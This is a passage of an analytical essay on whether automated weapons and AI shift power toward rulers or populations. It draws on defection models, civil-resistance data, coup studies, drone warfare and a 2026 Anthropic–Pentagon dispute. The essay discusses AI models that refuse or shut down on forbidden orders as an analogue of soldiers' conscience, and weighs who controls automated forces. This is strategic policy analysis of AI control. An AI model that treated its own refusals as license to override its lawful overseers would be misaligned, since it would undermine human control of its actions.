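With these numbers, revolt is not worthwhile if the probability of defection is below about 27 percent, since 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.27 is about 0.20. A ruler therefore does not have to replace every soldier. A commenter on Roff's Duck of Minerva post made a similar point, writing that the remote operators of riot-control robots could be few, and that a handful of armed loyalists could watch over them in one building.

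Suppose a ruler needs ten units to put down a revolt, each unit has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal counts as defection. The probability that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which gives the 40 percent chance of defection used above.

| Units the ruler needs | Chance that at least one refuses | Revolt's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
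| 7 | 30% | 22% |
| 6 | 26% | Just under 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 13% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 0 | 0% | 5% |

*Calculated from the values above.*

If machines did the work of four of the ten units, this revolt would no longer be worth the risk. The remaining six could also be the ruler's most loyal units, which would further lower the revolt's chance of success.

Real refusals affect one another. They can spread quickly, as they did in Petrograd, but the ruler may also find someone else to do the job. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, brought in troops from other parts of the country and crushed the movement within weeks. The 20 percent threshold also varies. People who expect the regime to kill them anyway may revolt at 5 percent.

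### Does defection decide whether revolts succeed?

The evidence that defection matters comes mainly from unarmed movements. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against states from 1900 to 2006, counting a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goals. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The rate for violent campaigns is well above the 11 percent that Balcells and Kalyvas found for rebels in irregular civil wars, but it covers a wider mix of conflicts, including resistance to foreign occupiers.

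Defection is part of their explanation for the difference. A soldier ordered to shoot unarmed people has more reason to worry about the political and personal consequences than one fighting armed rebels. Changing sides is also safer if the other side does not kill its prisoners. Soldiers are more likely to defect from a fight against a large and varied movement because it is more likely to include their friends and relatives. According to Levine's summary of their 2011 book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns in it led members of the security forces to defect.

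The gap between 60 percent and 5 percent in the calculation probably exaggerates how much defection alone contributes to a movement's success. Soldiers watch the crowds to guess who will win, and some defect because the ruler is already losing. A very large movement is also likely both to produce defections and to win for other reasons, such as a strike that shuts down the economy.

Strikes are a particular problem for the strong form of the argument. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines could clear the streets, but would find it harder to make people do skilled work well. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has accounted for around 60 percent of the US economy for over a century. While that remains roughly true, workers can hurt a government by striking, without having to persuade soldiers to disobey. Automated repression would be far more dangerous if the ruler could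 also replace the population's work, or if the country already depended on oil revenue.

Nonviolent movements have also been failing more often, even without automated armies to stop them. Erica Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 65 percent in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did much worse, at about 8 percent. Chenoweth thinks governments have become better at dividing and infiltrating movements, but puts more of the blame on the movements themselves, which had become smaller at their peak and relied more on street marches and less on strikes.

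The decline could be evidence against the defection argument, since rulers evidently have other ways to keep soldiers loyal or avoid needing them. But it could also mean that many populations are now close to the point where revolt stops being worthwhile. With the numbers used earlier, a revolt would still be worthwhile if the probability of defection fell from 0.8 to 0.6, but not if it fell from 0.4 to 0.2. Some of rulers' newer methods also depend on machines, such as the kind of surveillance that reached almost everyone in Xinjiang.

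### Two centuries of better weapons

Armies have long been replacing soldiers with equipment, so we can test part of the argument. In *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) recorded when each state's army or police began to use each of 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. They first collected the data to study repression, so they left out weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles. Their overall measure counts how many of the 29 a state uses or has moved beyond.

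In earlier work, the two found that states with better weapons had smaller armies for the same military spending. This supports the premise that technology reduces the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. Their *Jumping the Gun* (2023) argued that modern weapons reached many autocracies well before economic growth did, and that better-armed autocracies were less likely to become democratic.

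Decades earlier, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski had suggested that cheap rifles made it possible to arm very large numbers of conscripts, and that rulers who needed mass armies had reason to grant their soldiers political rights. Hariri and Wingender add that this pressure weakened once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete. Orwell also thought the rifle favoured ordinary people, but because rebels could get hold of it rather than because the state needed people to carry its rifles.

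This history fits the defection argument but does not quite confirm it. Better weapons make loyal soldiers more effective and other soldiers unnecessary, and either effect could keep an autocrat in power. Causation may also run the other way, since an autocrat who expects a revolt may buy more weapons. The data record whether a state has a weapon but not how many, and the most advanced weapon on the list, the armed drone, still has a crew. No state in the past two centuries has come close to needing no soldiers, and even Myanmar's army, with its jets and drones, needed conscripts.

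### Who else could refuse?

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on other people, because machines need engineers, fuel, spare parts and someone to give the orders. The Afghan air force similarly depended on foreign contractors, and Colombia's guided bombs required an American code.

Mechanics and programmers have less power to stop a massacre than soldiers do, mainly because their refusal takes longer to work. If every mechanic walked out and 2 percent of the remaining drones then failed each day, 87 percent would still fly after a week and 55 percent after a month, but a government can clear a city square in a night. Unlike infantrymen, who see the people they are about to shoot, mechanics and programmers also work far from the people the machines attack, and may be foreigners with no ties to them.

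The technicians who run automated weapons can be hard to replace. A ruler can often bring in soldiers from another province, as China did in 1989, but only a few dozen people may understand how a particular targeting system works. Besides refusing to work, they could damage the system or hand control of it to someone else. Outsiders can also seize equipment, as fighters in Mali did with a drone control station.

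A government could promise to keep a person in charge of every attack, but this would preserve the chance of refusal only if that person had the time and freedom to say no. An officer who approves a name every 20 seconds does little to restrain a ruler. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six state AI systems, including Israel's Lavender and the Chinese platform used in Xinjiang, and finds that human oversight can become worthless when the people using a system don't follow the rules.

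The machines might also refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and reject requests to help with a coup. This would give the machines something like a soldier's conscience, but the ruler would have to accept that they sometimes disobey. The US government objected strongly to that in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models to the US military under contracts that ruled out their use for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

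The company refused on 26 February, and its chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government can already buy. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove vital to national defence, but objected to them for now because today's systems were too unreliable and could not be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops.

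The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its spokesman as saying that it wanted the models for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic was putting military operations at risk. The Pentagon's position is based on a reasonable principle. In a democracy, elected leaders and the courts are supposed to decide how the army fights, and few people would want a company to choose which lawful orders soldiers can carry out.

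In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the rest of the government from using them. Courts have since disagreed about whether these actions were legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and blocked Trump's ban and one of two designations that Hegseth had made under different laws. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

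The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A commander under fire has good reason to fear that. But a model that shuts down when ordered to do something forbidden is also the closest machine equivalent to a soldier who refuses an order. It is hard to see how a government could eliminate all such shutdowns in battle and still keep them as a protection against its own abuse.

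The case gives little reason to hope that suppliers can replace soldiers as a restraint on rulers. Anthropic could withhold its own product, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying another, and it had even offered to help with the switch so that military operations would not suffer. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the August ruling in the company's favour left the department free to change suppliers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other firms will have noticed. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request to the full court, argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

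A ruler needs many military units at once to hold a country, so one unit's refusal can matter a great deal, but the ruler needs only one willing supplier of automated weapons. If each of five firms independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, there would still be about a 67 percent chance that at least one would sell. A state could also build its own system or adapt software that anyone can download.

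Refusal would be more effective if it spread through the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that during the dispute, more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on the military's use of its models. Firms short of skilled engineers may listen to such requests. Employees can protest like this in a country where courts sometimes rule against the government and the press reports the dispute. The autocrats Roff had in mind would be dealing with state-owned firms, or with engineers who could go to prison for refusing.

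### Could automated forces overthrow the ruler?

A ruler who relies on machines may have less to fear from crowds but more from whoever controls the machines. The nearest historical evidence is about armoured vehicles. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, studied 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 saw at least one coup attempt. The estimated chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5 percent for an army with no armoured vehicles, 1.8 percent for one more mechanized than about three quarters of the armies in the data, and about 0.6 percent for the most mechanized army.

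Tanks appear to make coups less likely, even though photographs of coups often show them outside a palace. Choulis and colleagues considered whether officers with new equipment are more content, but put more weight on the fear of soldiers fighting soldiers, partly because the result held when they controlled for military spending. Plotters have to recruit in secret and can't be sure who will join them. If they guess wrong, a clash between armoured units may kill many people on both sides. Tanks are also easy to see and usually have to drive in from bases outside the capital. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases to stop the plotters' tanks from leaving.

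Causation could partly run the other way, since a ruler who already fears a coup may not want to give the army tanks. But if the explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect robots to protect a ruler as armoured vehicles seem to have done. Officers may hesitate less to attempt a coup if the first casualties will be drones. A swarm can also take off from a warehouse in the city, so nobody can meet its crew at a barricade and persuade them to stop.

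A plot would also need fewer people. If each person the plotters approach has a 3 percent chance of reporting them, a plot that needs 50 people has a 22 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has an 86 percent chance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about this danger, which applies to democracies as well as dictatorships.

A ruler could respond by dividing control, so that no attack could begin unless, for example, three agencies approved it. Autocrats have long split their armed forces for the same reason, although Choulis and colleagues note that this makes armies less effective. Each agency could also refuse, which would bring back some of the dependence on obedience that automation was supposed to remove. A ruler who kept sole control would not have to bargain with anyone, but could lose control of the weapons through one disloyal engineer or stolen password.

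Neither choice does much for the population. The officials who share control might refuse to fire on a crowd, but they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and probably richer and closer to the ruler. An official who seized power would inherit the machines and need the population as little as the old ruler did. The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 held free elections a year later, but they led conscripts who were tired of fighting in Africa, and crowds in Lisbon had come out in support.

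## Under what conditions would automation favour the state or the population?

Automated weapons would tend to favour an armed group when a few of them can do most of the damage that matters. They would tend to favour a state when the advantage comes from watching many people and places at once, or from defences that only a rich buyer can afford. Several well-known writers expect the weaker side to gain more.

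T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer who studies strategy at the National Defense University, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that new technology is shifting the military balance towards armed groups. An army fighting insurgents depends on airfields, convoys and thousands of small outposts, and cheap drones that need no pilot would threaten all of them. If the army gathered its soldiers into fewer bases, it would lose contact with the population. In 2024 Hammes told the Institute for National Strategic Studies that events had generally confirmed his forecast that "small, smart, and many" weapons could overcome "few and exquisite" ones.

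Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned a Senate committee that armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa already had thousands of guided anti-tank missiles (*Disruptive Change in Warfare*, 2015). He added that defending against guided weapons costs more than attacking with them. He compared this with the machine gun, which helped Britain conquer parts of Africa before its European rivals acquired it too. In 1916, Britain lost 20,000 men in one day at the Somme, facing German machine guns. Germany was an industrial state, so this is weak evidence that new weapons reach the people an empire first used them against.

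The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks AI will spread much more easily than nuclear weapons did. She points out in *Democratizing Harm* (2021) that a nuclear bomb takes rare expertise and enormous resources, while companies and universities develop most AI and publish some of it. Islamic State flew about 300 drone missions over the Iraqi city of Mosul in one month, a third of them armed, using small drones that cost about $650 each, but it still lost the city in July 2017.

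In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) distinguishes closed periods of innovation, when governments develop expensive weapons in secret, from open ones, when anyone can buy and adapt new technology. She compares the present with the late nineteenth century. After Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, ordinary people could buy it cheaply, and a wave of anarchist attacks killed or injured thousands. Her history also gives reason to doubt that access to weapons brings political power. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881, but his son ruled more harshly, and the monarchy lasted until soldiers changed sides in 1917.

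Cronin herself accepts that technology companies and authoritarian states are now gaining power, and Scharre expects better computers to make hiding harder. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* adds that richer armies could use machines to send fewer troops abroad and watch whole conflict zones. It poses five questions that any forecaster should answer, about diminishing returns, reliability, non-lethal uses, access to parts, and countermeasures, but makes no forecast itself.

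### Do ten times as many drones have ten times the effect?

A state can nearly always buy more drones than the people fighting it, but this advantage matters less if the first few drones bring most of the benefit. One question raised in Georgetown Security Studies Review is whether 20 lethal drones would be worth at least ten times as much as one in a firefight, and the answer depends on the task.

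| Drones | Chance of destroying one target | Share of a district under watch | Drones that get past a defence able to stop ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 10 |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 40 |

*Invented values. Each drone has a 20 percent chance of destroying the target, so n drones succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Each can watch 1 percent of the district.*

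A group that wants to destroy one parked aircraft has a good chance with five drones, and an attacker with 50 is only 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The benefits of adding drones don't level off so early in surveillance, where 50 drones watch ten times as much ground as five. Against a strong defence, a small number of drones achieves nothing. Scharre (2014), in *The Coming Swarm*, argues that large numbers of cheap systems can overwhelm an enemy's defences, but this helps the weaker side only if it can afford large numbers.

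Cooperation between drones could make scale more valuable. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones working together would be very different from 10,000 drones each hunting for its own target. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes an American experiment in which the aircraft were simple enough for high-school students to build, and the difficult part was the software that let ten aircraft fight as a team.

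An armed group's best response is to choose its targets. A government has to defend thousands of places, while the group can concentrate its whole force on one that is poorly defended.

### How reliable does the software have to be?

Software may be reliable enough for an armed group long before it is reliable enough for a state. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that insurgents may accept errors that a liberal democracy would not. Hammes expects armed groups to give up the ability to call a drone back, which many Western governments want to keep.

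Insurgents also need less capable targeting software, because soldiers and their vehicles are easier to recognise than fighters in civilian clothes. Modestly reliable software therefore favours the group, and only much more reliable software would favour a state that wants to avoid killing civilians. Kreps doubts that even software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would be enough for such a state, because programmers cannot anticipate every situation, such as a child walking up to the target. A ruler who does not care about killing civilians can use much less reliable software.

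Hammes's experience suggests that armed groups will be slow to adopt autonomous weapons. All ten insurgent groups he worked with in the 1980s refused the cutting-edge technology that the United States encouraged them to use, because they did not trust it with their lives. By his account, commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for scouting until 2014 or for attacks until 2016. If that pattern holds, armed groups will adopt autonomous weapons once the technology is an ordinary consumer product, which may be years after armies do. Ukraine's forces have adapted much faster than Hammes expected, but Ukraine is a state with foreign backers, so armed groups may not adapt as quickly.

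### What if the machines only watch and carry?

Unarmed machines could change these wars more than armed ones, because a mistaken report usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that surveillance will help states more than insurgents. Insurgents already know where the government's buildings are, so they would learn little from better cameras. A state that cannot find its enemies has far more to gain, as in Deitchman's model of aimed fire. The state is also more likely to have the computers to store and analyse the images.

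Scharre argues that combining many kinds of sensor makes hiding harder, because a person has to hide from all of them at once. Someone with a 90 percent chance of evading each of ten independent sensors would evade all ten only about 35 percent of the time. In practice the chances are often not independent. For example, a fighter who lives at home and works in the fields looks like his neighbours to every sensor.

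Surveillance can also work against the state. Scharre notes that police have come under unprecedented scrutiny as information has become easier to copy and share. Such scrutiny protects people much more when their ruler has to worry about voters, courts or foreign allies.

Armies also want machines to carry supplies. The US Army said in 2017 that it aimed to run fully automated convoys during the 2020s (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*). Driverless trucks would expose fewer soldiers to roadside bombs, but they would also give soldiers one less reason to meet local people, which Lyall and Wilson would expect to worsen the identification problem.

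### Who can get the parts?

Hammes expects advanced manufacturing to produce tens of thousands of cheap drones. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review replies that what a hobbyist can do in a workshop is poor evidence of what insurgents can do in a war zone, where buying or building in bulk may expose them. It takes the homemade bombs of earlier wars as evidence that a determined group could make or smuggle some drones, though far fewer than thousands a day.

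Evidence from Myanmar supports the more cautious view. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) describes a rebel engineer there who makes drones in a cave with a 3-D printer but still needs parts from Chinese commercial models. An open border or a generous sponsor would favour the group by making such parts easier to get, while a neighbour that cooperates with the government would favour the state by making them harder to get.

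Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a handful of countries have long dominated AI expertise, data and chip-making, but they consider the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable and restrictions on hardware and software futile. Kreps also doubts that bans would work, since each government has a reason to keep the technology in case others do. She would prefer that manufacturers program their drones to stay out of certain places, such as military bases. That might prevent some attacks, but a ruler could demand the same restriction over a square where police were shooting protesters, which would prevent anyone from filming the shooting from the air.

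### Which side can afford the countermeasures?

In the late nineteenth century, some French naval thinkers expected small, cheap torpedo boats to end the dominance of large warships, and with it Britain's superiority at sea. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and destroyers, which were also small and fast. Rich navies could afford all of these.

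Drones could favour either side, depending on which defences work against them. If the best defence against a swarm is a large laser on a vehicle, states will have it and insurgents generally will not, because they could neither buy nor hide one. If no defence works well, soldiers in visible bases will be in danger everywhere. That would hurt armies, especially foreign ones, though a state could still attack with drones from a distance.

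Some defences against drones are cheap enough for both states and armed groups. Hammes writes that overhead cover, even a layer of dirt, can defeat the vast majority of drones. If both sides can protect themselves this way, drones will change less than either camp expects, and wars will depend more on the factors that decided them before, such as numbers, shelter and outside support.

### Meserole's two futures

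In 2018, Meserole combined many of these conditions into two possible futures. In one, capable systems become cheap and widespread, and insurgents can afford weapons nearly as good as any government's. He thought the balance might then shift slightly towards insurgents, and feared what attackers with swarms of drones could do in a city.

In the other future, automation favours scale. Governments with access to American or Chinese systems could recognise and track everyone, everywhere. Meserole calls this the "big brother" approach to insurgency. The state would no longer depend on civilians for information, and might know so much that it would hardly need to fight.

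He thought the most likely result was a mixture of the two, with much stronger insurgencies in weak or failing states and little room for insurgency elsewhere. Events since then have matched this prediction fairly well. Armed groups have used drones to take towns in Mali and Myanmar, while no insurgency has formed in Xinjiang. Gaza matches it less well, because Israel, a strong state, failed to prevent the attack of October 2023.

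The forecast is also hard to prove wrong if people call a state weak because an insurgency is growing there. A fair test would measure the state's strength beforehand, for example by how much tax it collects outside the capital. A weak government may also be able to gain strength from abroad, as Myanmar's army did in part by buying Chinese drones and jammers.

### Would foreign wars become easier to start?

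A government that sends machines abroad loses fewer soldiers, so it should face less opposition at home. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this to make wars more frequent, which could outweigh any reduction in deaths per war. They also think weaker sides, unable to kill the intervening state's soldiers, may turn to terrorism and assassination.

If strong states lose small wars because of the burden at home, as Mack's theory holds, automation could favour the state in a distant war by reducing its military deaths. Suppose voters will tolerate 3,000 such deaths. At 600 a year, the army has to leave after five years, but at 60 a year it could stay for fifty. American drones struck Pakistan for more than a decade without requiring voters to accept a ground war. In Afghanistan, the United States stayed for several years after its losses had fallen to a low level.

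The United States left Afghanistan and quickly ended its 2025 bombing of the Houthis, although few Americans were dying in either war. Low losses let a government keep fighting but do not give it a reason to. They may even make it easier to stop, because no leader has to explain to thousands of families why their relatives died for nothing.

In 2016 Hammes predicted that cheap, capable weapons would reduce America's ability to influence events by force, which is nearly the opposite of what Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear. Both predictions could come true in different wars. Machines make it easier to bomb from a distance, while cheap drones make it more dangerous to keep soldiers and aircraft in bases near the enemy. The danger to bases would matter more to an intervening state that needs to hold territory.

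Outside powers can also fight through proxies. Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones are cheaper to give away than most weapons and let a sponsor avoid its own casualties. They cite data showing that 91 non-state groups launched drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. Iran and Egypt supplied drones to Sudan's army, while the United Arab Emirates supplied them to the opposing Rapid Support Forces. Because both sides had outside help, neither could win quickly.

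Drones helped the rebel group M23 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2012–13 it had no air support and relied mainly on ambushes. In early 2025, with the help of Rwandan drone strikes, it captured Goma and Bukavu, the two main cities near the Rwandan border. United Nations experts reported that Rwanda had also sent thousands of soldiers, so drones only partly explain M23's gains.

### Three imagined cases

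The cases below are invented. They apply the arguments above to particular situations, and they are reasoning, not evidence.

A poor state facing a rural revolt might have a few hundred outposts, an army it often pays late and a handful of large drones. The rebels can buy commercial drones across an open border and send all of them against one outpost at a time, so a few drones give them most of the benefit of a larger fleet. Software that recognised army trucks would also help them. The government gains less from surveillance because it has few people to study the images and few troops to send when they find something.

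The army would probably retreat to the towns without losing the capital. A foreign patron could reverse much of this by supplying jammers and drones, and a neighbour could do the same by closing the border. Rebels who rely on villagers for food and recruits have some reason to treat them well, but those with a sponsor's machines need them less and could end up ruling them as harshly as the government did.

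In one scenario, a rich foreign occupier wants to keep a friendly government in office. It sends 5,000 soldiers where it would once have sent 50,000, and machines patrol the roads and watch the towns. It has plenty of drones and can pay for the best countermeasures. The insurgents rarely manage to kill a foreign soldier, so they kill local police officers, judges and interpreters instead.

The machines would help the occupier stay, but they would not make the local government more popular. Hammes argues that outsiders cannot force a government to be legitimate, and that the United States has done best with small missions that advised local forces, as in the Philippines and Colombia. The most likely result is a longer occupation that still fails to end the war. If the insurgents could reliably hit its remaining bases, the occupier might leave sooner, or it might bomb more heavily. For the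 population, decades of stalemate could be worse than an early victory by either side.

Nearly every condition favours a rich authoritarian state facing protesters in its own cities. Camera footage and phone records are most useful to whoever can collect them on a large scale. The state can also restrict what shops sell, jam the protesters' drones, and manage with inaccurate software.

Cheap technology would still help protesters organise. Cronin mentions that Hong Kong's protesters used shortwave radios alongside smartphones in 2019. They brought out enormous crowds, but Beijing imposed a national security law the next year and the mass protests ended. That government relied on human police, whereas a ruler with automated forces would also have little reason to fear defection. Scharre can imagine that such forces might have kept some of eastern Europe's communist governments in power in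 1989, but he is less sure how large the effect would be.

In this case, people's best hope is a long strike, which could force concessions if the ruler still needs their labour. Otherwise, they would have to hope for a split among the few who control the machines.
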